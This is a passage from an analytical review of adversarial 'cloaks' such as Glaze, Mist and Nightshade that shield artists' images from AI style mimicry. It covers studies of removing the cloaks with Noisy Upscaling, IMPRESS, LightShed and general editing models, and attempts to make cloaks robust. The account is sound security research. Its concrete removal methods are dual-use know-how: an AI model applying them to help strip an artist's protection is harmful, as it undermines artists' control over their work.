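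But the same note reports that the cleaned pictures looked better when the team ran the attack with its inventors' code than with their own version, so the quality lost in removing a cloak depends partly on the code. The type of art that is hardest to clean also depends on the method, so a mimic can choose the method that suits the art. In the tests of IMPRESS, smooth, realist painting was the hardest to clean, whereas the 2024 note describes smooth, flat art as the most vulnerable to Noisy Upscaling.

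Sandoval-Segura and colleagues go further and argue that a suitable cleaning method must exist. People can still recognise what a cloaked picture shows, so human vision already recovers the content despite the cloak. This is persuasive in principle for photographs of objects, but it doesn't supply a working tool. Recognising a dog is also easier than reproducing the surface of an oil painting, though a skilled copyist can do that too from the cloaked picture alone.

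The value of h is also uncertain. When artists' ratings are used to measure protection, a mimic who gets poor pictures counts as having failed. But the Glaze project's website says that popular artists already find low-quality copies of their work online, and that these dilute their reputation. In the 2023 survey, several artists said they could tell imitations from real work on close inspection but doubted that the public would notice.

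## What did an independent test on artists' images find?

Hönig and colleagues addressed two gaps in the Glaze team's tests in a study released in June 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The earlier tests could not show whether an imitation had failed because the cloak survived or because cleaning had spoiled the art, and they did not include a mimic who repaired the pictures before training. None of the four researchers had helped develop the cloaks, but two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had co-written the 2021 paper arguing that face cloaks cannot keep up with new recognisers, so they already had reasons to expect cloaks to fail.

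### Ten artists, three tools and a forced choice

The study covers ten artists. Five are historical: Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. The other five are living artists who post on ArtStation, and the researchers checked that the base model could not already imitate them by name. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, with Mist in its encoder mode, and with Anti-DreamBooth, which they adapted from faces to art.

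The researchers gave Mist and Anti-DreamBooth a perturbation budget of 8/255. They could not give Glaze the same budget, because its limit is perceptual and its developers declined to share the code. Instead, they ran the public Windows program at its strongest setting, which they judged to change the pictures no more than the other two tools did. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of which tool protects best.

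The mimic in the study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a widely used script, either on the cloaked pictures as they were or after cleaning. There were four ways of cleaning:

- adding Gaussian noise;
- diffusion purification, with a newer model than the one being fine-tuned;
- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then runs an upscaler that has learned to remove it;
- IMPRESS++, an extended version of the IMPRESS method, which also changes how the fine-tuned model generates pictures.

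Each fine-tuned model then drew the same ten prompts, ranging from "a mountain" to "a village in a thunderstorm". The researchers paired every picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked art. Five people looked at each pair next to samples of the artist's real work. They chose the picture with the higher quality and, separately, the one that fitted the artist's style better if they ignored quality. For each artist,

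mimicry success rate = votes for the picture from cloaked art ÷ (10 prompts × 5 raters).

Raters had to choose one picture from each pair, so a rate of 50% means no difference, while 0% means that the imitation from cloaked art always looked worse. These are the averages over the ten artists, in per cent, with quality before the slash and style after it:

| What the mimic did | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
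|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without cleaning | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 | 11.6 / 21.8 |
| Added noise | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 | 20.6 / 31.2 |
| Used diffusion purification | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 | 26.6 / 31.0 |
| Used IMPRESS++ | 35.4 / 27.8 | 37.4 / 31.6 | 32.2 / 28.6 |
| Used Noisy Upscaling | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 | 45.0 / 44.0 |
| Kept the best of the four for each prompt | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 | 56.6 / 52.4 |

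A simple model makes these rates easier to interpret. Suppose that in a share d of the pairs, the imitation from cloaked art is plainly worse and every rater rejects it. In the rest, raters see no difference and choose at random. The success rate is then (1 − d) × 50%. For quality, Noisy Upscaling lowers d from 56% to 21% with Glaze and from 82% to 14% with Mist. Real ratings are messier, but the model is a fair guide to the scale. Noisy Upscaling removed most but not all of the visible damage.

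The table also suggests that repairing pictures before training helps. Noise alone raised the quality rate for Anti-DreamBooth from 11.6% to 20.6%, while Noisy Upscaling raised it to 45.0%. For Glaze, Noisy Upscaling's gain over noise alone was much smaller, about ten points. Noisy Upscaling and noise alone used different amounts of noise, so the difference between their results doesn't exactly measure the effect of the repair step.

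Each figure for a single method is based on 500 votes on 100 pairs. Chance can easily move such a figure by two points, or by about five if the five people who judge a pair tend to agree. Noisy Upscaling's four-point lead over diffusion purification on Glaze's style score could therefore be due to chance, as could the slight drop in that score after IMPRESS++. The rise from 9.0% to 42.8% for Mist is too large to be explained by chance.

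### What the best of four means

The last row goes above 50% because of how Hönig and colleagues selected the images, not because imitations from cloaked art were better than imitations from uncloaked art. For each prompt, they took the picture from whichever method the raters had liked most and compared it with a single picture from the model trained on uncloaked art.

If all four methods had undone the cloak completely, every vote would have been a coin toss. Picking the method that won the most of its ten votes, five on quality and five on style, would still have given an average of about 66%, or more if raters tended to agree with one another. The measured averages of 51% to 62% are lower, which fits four methods that each leave some damage behind.

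A mimic can do what the row describes, cleaning the art in four ways and keeping the best result. But someone with uncloaked art can also make four pictures and keep the best, and Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline had only one attempt. The row shows that a persistent mimic with cloaked art can usually match one attempt from uncloaked art, which may be enough for someone who wants a usable copy.

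### Why Glaze did badly even before cleaning

With no cleaning, the success rates for Glaze were 22.2% and 30.8%, although the Glaze team's own results implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the fine-tuning script. They asked the Glaze team for its original script and found that it used a different software library and different settings. It also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas the Glaze paper names version 2.1.

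They ran both scripts on Glaze-cloaked pictures by Stas Voloshin, a living artist who works in a cartoon style under the name nulevoy. The cloak worked against the Glaze team's script but mostly failed against their own. The Glaze team's script also made much worse imitations from Voloshin's uncloaked art, which the researchers think may be due to its older base model. Both base models use the same encoder, which is the part Glaze targets, so an encoder mismatch cannot explain the difference in protection. If a script barely captures a style from clean pictures, a small disturbance may be enough to make it fail.

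This comparison shows example pictures for one artist. Hönig and colleagues did not repeat their whole study with the other script, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the script.

Some of the gap may come from differences in how the studies measured success. The 10% ceiling assumes that artists' verdicts in the Glaze study apply to single pictures, but those artists judged four imitations at a time. An artist could reasonably call the protection successful when three of the four were bad, and the fourth might still win a side-by-side comparison. People also have to guess when they can't see a difference between two pictures, which pulls the rate up towards 50%.

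For the same reasons, the two headline rates can't be compared directly. Shan and colleagues reported a protection success rate above 85% after cleaning, and Hönig and colleagues reported a mimicry success rate of about 40%. Subtracting the 40% from 100% doesn't show that protection dropped from 85% to 60%, because the same calculation would give a cloak with no effect a protection rate of 50%.

A weak base model also skews the two measures in opposite directions. Some artists in the Glaze study seem to have counted DALL·E-mega's poor imitations as successful protection. In a side-by-side comparison of two failed imitations, raters would split about evenly, which would look like complete success for the mimic. To check for this, Hönig and colleagues had people rate imitations made from uncloaked art on a five-point scale, and over 70% reproduced the style successfully. In the remaining cases,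 an even split may mean only that both pictures were equally far from the artist's style.

### How far to trust the raters

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Careless raters are a problem in this design because random answers push the rate towards 50%, which makes the mimicry look more successful. In a pilot study, the answers were barely better than random.

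The researchers then restricted the study to people on desktop computers and trained them on six pairs with clear answers. Before the two main questions, raters answered four others about noise, flaws, detail and how well the picture fitted the prompt. Each session also included 20 control pairs. Ten paired a picture with a copy that had added noise, and ten paired it with a version that looked like a photograph. The researchers kept answers only from people who got at least 80% of the controls right.

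The sessions were still long, at 176 pairs and an estimated 90 minutes for $24, so people may have guessed more as they tired. But when judging quality, the same people rejected 91% of the imitations made from uncleaned, Mist-cloaked art, which they could not have done by guessing, so they would probably have noticed similar damage after Noisy Upscaling. They also agreed with each other less often about the pictures made after Noisy Upscaling, as expected if the differences had become hard to see.

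The raters' answers about style are less convincing. For Hopper's paintings with a Mist cloak and no cleaning, nobody preferred the imitation on quality, yet 38% of the votes favored it on how well it fitted his style. Perhaps the style came through the damage, or perhaps people without training in art find style hard to judge when a picture is full of flaws, and guess. A painter might see differences that these raters missed. A few artists told the researchers that the methods had worked on their own styles, but there were too few for a statistical test.

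Hönig and colleagues also tested whether Noisy Upscaling harms art that has no cloak, which the Glaze team did not check in its noise and JPEG tests. They applied it to two original works by each of six artists and asked raters to compare each result with its original. Raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style. With 60 votes on 12 pictures, the test can rule out heavy damage but not a moderate loss. Raters judged the pictures, not imitations made from them, so a loss too small to see in one picture could still affect what a model learns.

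### Artists with very different results

The averages hide a wide spread. These are the success rates for Glaze, in per cent, for each artist:

| Artist | Quality, no cleaning | Quality, Noisy Upscaling | Style, no cleaning | Style, Noisy Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living artist 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Living artist 2 | 12 | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| Living artist 3 | 12 | 34 | 24 | 32 |
| Living artist 4 | 22 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
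| Living artist 5 | 18 | 40 | 12 | 32 |
| Dürer | 2 | 26 | 22 | 38 |
| Mucha | 40 | 56 | 48 | 52 |
| Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 42 | 34 | 26 | 44 |
| Munch | 40 | 38 | 38 | 48 |
| Hopper | 26 | 56 | 38 | 38 |

Each number comes from 50 votes, probably by the same five people for any one artist, so chance can easily shift it by ten points. The gap between living artist 1 and living artist 4 is too large to be due to chance. After Noisy Upscaling, the cloak had hardly any effect on imitations of living artist 4, but it kept most of its effect on the quality of imitations of living artist 1.

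Hönig and colleagues found that cleaning worked worst for artists whom the model imitated poorly even from uncloaked art, such as living artist 1. These artists kept the most protection, but they were also the least at risk from mimicry. The finding is a little surprising, because a poor baseline should be easy to match. Perhaps the model can only just learn such a style, so any detail that cleaning removes matters more.

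The researchers examined the pairs in which all five raters preferred the uncloaked model's picture to the one made after Noisy Upscaling. In many of these pairs, the picture made after upscaling was clear and resembled the uncloaked model's, but neither matched the artist's style. This suggests that many of the remaining failures came from the generator rather than a surviving cloak, though the researchers were judging their own method.

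In their 2023 reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues wrote that cleaning had a limited effect for artists who were not well-known historical figures already present in the base model's training data. In the independent test, Noisy Upscaling reached 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the living ones across all three tools. For Glaze alone, with the two questions averaged, it reached 43% for the historical artists and 38% for the living ones, but living artist 1 accounts for nearly all of that gap. The other four living artists average 42%.

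Before cleaning, Glaze protected the living artists better than the historical ones. Imitations of the living artists' work won 14% of the votes on quality, against 30% for the historical artists. This is likely because the base model already knows the famous styles, a problem Glaze's website warns about. With only five artists in each group, one unusual artist can change these averages a lot, and Hönig and colleagues say a larger study would help to explain the differences.

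A protection tool has to work for every artist who relies on it, while a mimic may want to copy only one. The artists also had no way to learn how well the three tools protected their particular styles, because none of the tools provides that information.

### Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2

After the ratings were complete, the Glaze team released version 2.0. In release notes dated 15 April 2024, from Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024), the team promised much better robustness against several versions of Stable Diffusion, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons, with less noticeable changes to the picture. Softpedia lists these notes under the older version number 1.1.1, but Hönig and colleagues quote the same robustness promise from the official release of 2.0.

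They could not rerun the whole study, so they tested 2.0 at its strongest setting on Voloshin's cartoons, the kind of art the promise was about. The changes were more visible than with 1.1.1, and Noisy Upscaling still allowed almost perfect mimicry. They found the same with a new version of Mist.

These results are example pictures of one artist's work, without ratings. Voloshin was also the first ArtStation artist the researchers experimented with, so their methods may suit his pictures particularly well. The result is a fair test of the promise about smooth art, but it is little evidence of how 2.0 performs on an oil painting with heavy brushwork.

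Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the developers before publication. The Glaze Project confirmed part of the result in a published reply. It found in its own tests that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0.

According to the reply, removing a cloak this way strips more style from textured art than from smooth, flat art, and some of the ratings fit this. With Glaze after Noisy Upscaling, Mucha, whose posters have clear outlines and flat colours, scored 56% on quality, and Dürer, whose work is full of fine line, scored 26%. But Dürer reached 42% when the cloak came from Anti-DreamBooth, so texture can't be the whole explanation. The quality losses reported in the reply are also hard to reconcile with the raters' even split on cleaned originals, unless the losses occur in pictures unlike those 12 or only trained viewers notice them. The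 reply includes sample pictures but no ratings, so it can't settle the matter.

The team responded by changing the 2.0 algorithm and releasing version 2.1, which it described as a set of short-term adjustments ahead of a stronger update. It showed examples on detailed photographs, textured art and art with smooth colour, and said the effect of Noisy Upscaling still varied a good deal between styles and artists. Shan and colleagues mention only graphics-card support as new in the current version, 2.2, so the protection itself seems to date from June 2024.

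### The dispute over imperfect protection

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists "a false sense of security". They argue that an artist who trusts a weak cloak may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline, and so end up worse off than a more cautious artist who uses no tool. Cloaks also make the published art look slightly worse.

The Glaze Project reads the paper as arguing that nobody should release tools that might break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. It disagrees, comparing Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although none is future-proof. It says that artists are harmed every day, and that most of them understand that protecting their work is a continuing struggle.

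The paper's warning is narrower than the Glaze Project's summary of it. Imperfect protection is worse than none only for people who take more risk because of it. An artist who would have posted the same pictures anyway still benefits from a cloak that cleaning mostly removes, because cleaning takes the mimic some time and a mimic who doesn't clean gets worse copies. But an artist who posts only because of the cloak depends on it surviving cleaning.

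Shan and colleagues' own survey suggests that there are many artists of each kind. Over 95% of the artists they asked posted work online. Of these, 53% had reduced or removed their online art because of AI mimicry, or expected to, and 55% thought that doing so would seriously affect their careers. The survey predates Glaze's public release, so it records what artists intended without it. The researchers' worry applies to any of that 53% who kept posting because of Glaze, but mostly not to any who had to post to earn a living.

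Most artists don't seem to mind the visual changes much. Shan and colleagues asked 1,156 artists, and more than 92% were willing to post cloaked art at the perturbation budget used in the Glaze tests. About a third were willing even at four times that budget, where anyone can see the changes. An artist called Zakuga told Scientific American that the visible changes were a "necessary sacrifice".

The comparison with virus scanners is weaker because an updated scanner protects the same computer the next day, while an updated cloak protects only the pictures an artist posts afterwards. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, compares a broken cloak to a broken encryption method. A company can switch to a new cipher, but anyone who has already copied the old encrypted files can read them. Similarly, a mimic can remove a broken cloak from pictures they have already downloaded.

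The Glaze Project expects artists to cloak their pictures again with each new version of Glaze and replace the old files. The original version took about 7 minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, or about 36 hours for 300 pictures, although VentureBeat reports that Glaze 2 is 50% to 500% faster.

Cloaking new pictures may still become more useful as an artist's style changes and they post more work. In Shan and colleagues' survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their older styles. Among artists who already had work online, over 40% expected to increase the number of pictures by more than a quarter within a year.

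Hönig and colleagues argue that the cloaks did not protect artists even temporarily. Every ingredient of their methods existed before the cloaks came out, so even a low-skilled mimic could have got round the tools from the start. The study offers no evidence that any mimic did. Glaze's developers saw several public attempts to defeat it in the three months after its release in March 2023. They describe the two most serious, a way of imitating an artist from a single picture and the smoothing tool AdverseCleaner. Neither worked in the examples they show. Researchers were the first to describe a convincing way past Glaze, 15 months after its release.

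By publishing, the researchers also gave the method to mimics who might never have found it. Carlini accepts that some flaws should stay private until the developers have fixed them, such as one in his university's enrolment system that he kept quiet for four years. He argues that cloaks are different because nobody can repair the pictures already online, and each day of delay would have led more artists to rely on a broken tool. His argument is persuasive if artists hear about the result and become more careful, but for those who had already posted everything, publication only made the attack easier.

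It is hard to say how many people this affects. Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, when every copy was an early version. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million by June 2025. These figures may overstate the number of artists, since one person may download several versions. The Glaze Project says that nearly all artists understand the limits of its tools, but it cites no survey of what they believe.

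## Do learned removers and general image-editing models clean better?

Noisy Upscaling uses an upscaler that was not designed to remove cloaks. Other researchers have built tools for that purpose, including one that learns what a particular cloak looks like. More recently, Pleimling and colleagues asked general image-editing models to remove the noise from cloaked pictures. The general models did better in most of the tests, but partly because they changed the picture somewhat.

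### IMPRESS and the reply to it

An encoder cloak moves a picture's latent close to another picture's, so a cloaked picture changes more than an uncloaked one when it is encoded and decoded. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) saw this in *IMPRESS* when they cloaked a Monet painting with Glaze. Stable Diffusion's reconstruction of the cloaked painting moved noticeably towards the cloak's target style, while the uncloaked painting came back almost unchanged.

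IMPRESS looks for a picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖² + α × (the amount by which LPIPS(x′, cloaked picture) exceeds p).

The squared term measures the gap between a picture and its reconstruction. The other term is zero until the visible difference between x′ and the cloaked picture exceeds the limit p, and α sets its weight beyond that point. The program starts from the cloaked picture and adjusts the pixels, much as a cloaking program does, so in effect it adds a perturbation that works against the cloak.

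Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 works by an artist and had a classifier sort the imitations into 39 art genres. They counted an imitation as successful if the artist's genre was among the classifier's top three.

| Training art | Imitations with the right genre in the top three |
|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 95.4% |
| Cloaked | 42.9% |
| Cloaked, then noise | 40.9% |
| Cloaked, then JPEG | 67.6% |
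| Cloaked, then shrunk and enlarged | 68.0% |
| Cloaked, then IMPRESS | 82.3% |

With a different classifier, based on CLIP, IMPRESS scored even closer to uncloaked art, at 87.0% against 90.8%. But Cao and colleagues tried each simple treatment at only one setting. They used JPEG quality 15, far below the 65 to 95 that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend testing, so milder compression might have narrowed the lead. IMPRESS had no clear lead on photographs cloaked with PhotoGuard against AI editing. On a scale where 1 means the edit matched an edit of the uncloaked photograph, cloaked photographs scored 0.41 uncleaned, 0.49 after IMPRESS and 0.52 after JPEG compression.

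Shan and colleagues objected that the test used famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. But IMPRESS also did badly on two other historical painters, Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, whose paintings have smooth surfaces. Shan and colleagues think this is because IMPRESS has to find the exact smooth surface, and small errors are visible. They had also found that IMPRESS blurs uncloaked art. This is probably because Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 picture into 16,384, so even an uncloaked picture loses some fine detail in reconstruction. IMPRESS can remove the difference between a picture and its reconstruction by deleting detail that the decoder cannot reproduce.

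The ratings that Hönig and colleagues collected fit this explanation. IMPRESS++, their extended version of IMPRESS, had the lowest style score of their four cleaning methods against each of the three cloaks, although it scored fairly well on quality.

Cao and colleagues also tried adding the reconstruction gap to the cloak's own objective, so that the cloak would leave less of a trace. At the most effective weight, IMPRESS still raised the CLIP score from 40.8% to 81.9%. At a much higher weight, the cloak failed even without cleaning, with 77.1% of imitations in the right genre. Shrinking the gap conflicts with cloaking because an encoder cloak works by giving the picture a latent that decodes into something else.

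### Purifiers adapted to art

GrIDPure and PDM-Pure, both from 2024, adapt diffusion purification to cloaked art. GrIDPure cuts a large picture into overlapping tiles because its purifier was trained on small pictures. It cleans each tile lightly, averages the overlaps and repeats. Many light passes should disturb the layout less than one heavy pass. PDM-Pure rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model that works on pixels, because its developers found that cloaks computed against latent diffusion models hardly affect pixel-based ones.

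That resistance doesn't guarantee a good copy, since PDM-Pure also badly damaged uncloaked photographs in the tests by Styborski and colleagues.

### LightShed and Nightshade

Anyone can download Glaze or Nightshade, run it on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. Subtracting one from the other gives the exact cloak. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, use such examples to train a network that estimates the cloak from the cloaked picture alone. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps:

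1. The network suppresses the picture's content and outputs an estimate δ̂ of the cloak.
2. The program computes the estimate's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the picture as cloaked if the entropy is above a threshold.
3. If it flags the picture, it subtracts the estimate.

The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the estimate's values that equal i. If the network finds no cloak and returns a blank, H is 0. If half the values are +8 and half are −8, H is 1 bit. Real estimates are less tidy, but the principle is the same.

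Subtraction leaves

cleaned picture = original + (δ − δ̂),

so whatever the network gets wrong stays in the picture. If it recovers 90% of a cloak of 8 levels, less than one level remains. If it has learned the wrong pattern, subtraction can add a new error to the old cloak. The project page for LightShed says that removal serves to "restore the image to its original, unprotected form", which would require a perfect estimate.

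LightShed's best-known result is that it flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no unaltered ones. This accuracy lets a mimic clean only the cloaked pictures, but it doesn't measure how much of a cloak remains after subtraction. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports that LightShed also accurately reconstructs cloaks from several tools, including Glaze, even after moderate processing, and attributes this to the cloaks' regular structure.

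Detection matters especially for Nightshade. Unlike Glaze, it targets companies that train large models on pictures from across the web, and it attacks the link between a word and what the word depicts. For example, it can shift the latent of a dog picture towards that of a cat while people still see a dog. Because the caption is still "dog", a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

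Nightshade's developers report that fewer than 100 altered pictures can corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to a word. They say on their website that the effect survives cropping, compression, smoothing and added noise. A trainer with LightShed wouldn't need those methods. At its reported detection rate, one altered picture in 5,000 would get through, so someone would have to publish about 500,000 altered pictures of dogs to get 100 past the filter. That rate applies to tools LightShed has been trained on, but a trainer can make new training examples whenever a new version of a tool comes out.

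If a trainer discards every picture flagged as cloaked, the artists' work stays out of the model, which is what many of them want. Removing the cloak is worse for the artist because the trainer can then use the picture. LightShed's developers share their code only on request and only for research, which slows down a casual mimic but not a company that can train its own version.

### Asking a general model to remove the noise

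Pleimling and colleagues tested five general models that generate a new picture from an existing one and a written instruction. Four were diffusion models anyone can download, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.9 billion parameters, to FLUX.1, with 12 billion. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the models short instructions to denoise or smooth the picture and did not adapt them to any particular cloak.

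They compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a 2024 tool for removing cloaks such as Mist. INSIGHT starts from a photograph of the cloaked picture. The photograph captures little of the cloak, which people also mostly can't see, so it serves as a guide to how the picture should look. The tool then adjusts the cloaked picture until Stable Diffusion's encoder and denoiser respond to it much as they do to the photograph.

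The test used 19 Van Gogh paintings cloaked with Mist, all that INSIGHT's developers could supply. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each version of the set, generated 1,000 pictures and had CLIP classify them among 40 painting styles. They also measured how much the training pictures differed from the uncloaked paintings. The distances below are typical differences per colour value, calculated as 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20) from their PSNR scores, which measure pixel error. A structure score of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

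| Training pictures | Right style in top three | Right style first | Distance from original (levels of 255) | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked with Mist | 1.3% | 0.0% | about 13 | 0.81 |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT | 48.2% | 0.7% | about 32 | 0.39 |
| Cleaned with FLUX | 74.6% | 4.1% | about 27 | 0.43 |

FLUX clearly beat the specialised tool on the top-three measure. Guessing would put the right style in the top three 7.5% of the time. The cloaked imitations scored below that, so the cloak had pushed them away from the right style, and FLUX reversed this. But the right style was post-impressionism, a label that also fits Cézanne and Gauguin. Even after FLUX, CLIP's first choice was a different style for 96% of the pictures. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the uncloaked paintings, so FLUX's 74.6% could be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

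Cleaning with FLUX also left the paintings about twice as far from the originals as the cloaked versions were, and much of the fine structure no longer matched. Liu and Wei found the same pattern with diffusion purification of small photographs.

FLUX may succeed partly because its encoder differs from Stable Diffusion's, so a cloak computed against Stable Diffusion's encoder does not necessarily shift FLUX's latents.

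### Cats instead of paintings

To compare general models with LightShed and Noisy Upscaling, Pleimling and colleagues used 100 photographs of cats. They cloaked them with the latest version of Mist, cleaned them, and used textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion a new word from each group of five. Fifteen people then compared pictures from these models with pictures from models trained on uncloaked photographs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. With at most 20 pairs per row, these are the shares in which the picture from uncloaked photographs won:

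| Treatment of the cloaked photographs | Less noise | More detail | Better fits "cat" | More realistic overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 59% | 38% | 44% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 100% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% | 0% | 18% |

Mist made the generated pictures noisier but barely affected whether they showed a convincing cat. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether cleaning can recover something a cloak has really hidden, because there was little to fix apart from the noise. Noisy Upscaling seems to have given worse results than leaving the cloak in place. LightShed also did badly, losing to uncloaked photographs in over 85% of pairs on every question. With FLUX, the raters saw no clear difference from uncloaked photographs in how well the pictures showed a cat.

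In a separate study, six people compared GPT-4o with the two specialised methods. They chose GPT-4o in 87% to 100% of the pairs on each question.

LightShed's failure on Mist is hard to interpret. The network had trained on Mist, but Pleimling and colleagues reduced its output size from 512 by 512 pixels to 256 by 256 to match their photographs, and the fine patterns it learned may not carry over to the smaller size. They also enlarged the photographs to 512 by 512 with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler before denoising them with FLUX or GPT-4o, which gave the general models an extra cleaning step that LightShed did not have. Noisy Upscaling had also done far better against Mist in Hönig and colleagues' test on artists' work. Pleimling and colleagues used smaller pictures, photographs instead of art and a different training method, any of which could explain the difference.

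### Does it help to know the cloak?

A smaller experiment tests more directly whether learning from examples helps. UnGANable protects face photographs against an older kind of generator that must reconstruct a face before editing it. Pleimling and colleagues counted how often the reconstruction matched the person after cleaning, using photographs where the cloak had worked every time before cleaning. The match rate was 48% with an older diffusion purifier that works on pixels, 63% with blurring, 64% with Stable Diffusion XL and nearly 78% with Stable Diffusion 3. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on pairs of cloaked and uncloaked faces raised its rate to 70%, a gain of six points, compared with 14 from switching to Stable Diffusion 3 without such training.

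Pleimling and colleagues conclude that models working on latents clean better than those working on pixels, the opposite of what PDM-Pure would suggest. They report the same result for watermarks. But the pixel model was trained on celebrity faces for the face test and on ImageNet for the watermark tests, while the others were trained on very large collections of web images, so the comparison doesn't settle whether working on latents is better. Newer and larger models did not always clean better either. Against VINE, a watermark placed in coarse patterns, FLUX left 88% of marks detectable, while the smaller Stable Diffusion XL left 72%.

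Knowing how a watermark works can still beat a powerful general model. Pleimling and colleagues noticed that much of the VINE watermark sat along the picture's edges. Cropping off 0.7% of the picture and resizing it left only 7% of marks detectable. On another robust watermark, UnMarker, a tool built to remove watermarks, did worse than GPT-4o at first. Adding a 10% crop to each reversed the order, and detection fell to 18% with UnMarker and 56% with GPT-4o.

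General image-editing models did well against SIREN, a coating designed to carry over into the pictures a fine-tuned model generates so that the owner can trace them. Cleaning the training pictures with FLUX cut the share of successful traces from 100% to under 2%, while the best specialised watermark remover left it at 59%. In two trials, building the denoiser into the protection did not produce a reliable defence.

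### When the cleaner redraws the picture

Training on cat photographs cleaned by GPT-4o produced better pictures than training on uncloaked photographs, so GPT-4o must have made the photographs look better as well as removing the cloak. The same happened with faces, where an automatic quality score rose from 0.54 for the original photographs to 0.64 for GPT-4o's versions. In the watermark tests, GPT-4o slightly changed the appearance of a white tiger wearing a crown.

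Pleimling and colleagues noticed that such improvements made their usual measures, which compare a picture with the original, "ineffective", so for GPT-4o they used scores that rate a picture by itself. These scores can show that a result is sharp and free of noise, but not whether it still contains the original artist's detail, so a completely new painting could score just as well.

Redrawing details hardly matters for a photograph of a cat, but in a painting a general model may replace the artist's own way of handling edges, colour and texture with whatever is common in its training data. LightShed has an advantage in principle because it only subtracts its estimate of the cloak. If that estimate stays within the cloak's budget, no pixel can end up more than twice the budget away from the original, whereas a model that redraws the picture has no such limit.

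The FLUX test on Van Gogh measured fidelity to the originals, but its two scores are crude. They penalise a brushstroke that has moved by a pixel even if the style is intact, and they treat a colour shift and a lost texture as similar errors. No artists or ordinary raters judged whether the cleaned paintings still looked like Van Gogh's work. Pleimling and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o on the cloaked paintings.

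Van Gogh is also an unusually easy case, because a general model's training data probably included his paintings many times, which helps it fill in damaged brushwork. With a living painter whose work was rare or absent in that data, the model has to guess. The result may look good and still be wrong, and a generator fine-tuned on 20 such pictures would learn the editing model's style along with the painter's. A fair test would have a general model redraw uncloaked work by little-known artists, fine-tune a generator on the results, and ask those artists whether they recognise their own style.

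## Can a cloak be made to survive cleaning?

Most of the cloaks that cleaning has defeated came from programs that were not designed to withstand it. Since 2024, several groups have designed cloaks that are. Some simulate the cleaning while computing the cloak, some change the cloak's pattern so that it looks less like noise, and some try to make the cleaning model fail. In their developers' tests, these cloaks survive cleaning better than Glaze or Mist, though the headline figures often overstate the improvement.

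### Simulating the cleaning

An owner who expects cleaning can look for the change δ that maximises

the average, over random cleanings g, of the model's training error on g(x + δ),

while staying within the perturbation budget. This is expectation over transformation, which earlier researchers used to make the plastic turtle. MetaCloak, a 2024 tool for protecting faces, applies it to fine-tuning. Its program keeps five stand-in models at different stages of fine-tuning, so that the cloak doesn't depend on one moment in the mimic's training. Before each update it randomly blurs, flips or crops the pictures, then adjusts the cloak to raise the stand-ins' error.

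*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) added JPEG compression to the random cleanings. JPEG's rounding leaves no usable gradient, so the program gives the rounding step a slope of 1 when it works backwards, much as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat JPEG as a defence for classifiers. The compression starts almost lossless and gets harsher over the first half of the computation, because heavy rounding gives unreliable directions at the start. This should move the cloak into the coarser patterns that JPEG keeps.

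Fardin and colleagues say that JPEG removes 60% to 80% of the protective signal in earlier cloaks, but they report no measurement of this for any of those cloaks. Their nearest evidence is an analysis of how much of each JPEG wave pattern survives compression. At quality 50, the harshest setting they tested, 56.5% of the high-frequency signal survived, so JPEG removed less than half of it. Only the finest patterns lost 80% or more. Nasyrov and colleagues found that Instagram compresses at about quality 80, which rounds the signal much less coarsely. The 80% figure therefore describes an extreme case for the finest detail rather than the typical loss for a whole cloak.

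For their own cloak they report a survival rate of 91.3%, using this score:

survival = √(cos(δ, δ′) × min(1, ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖)).

Here δ is the cloak before compression, and δ′ is the difference between the compressed cloaked picture and the compressed original. The cosine is 1 if the two patterns point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Compressing both pictures is a good choice because it leaves out most of the error that JPEG adds to any picture. That error made the histogram of Styborski and colleagues harder to interpret. But the square root makes the result look better, since a score of 91.3% means the product under the root is about 83%.

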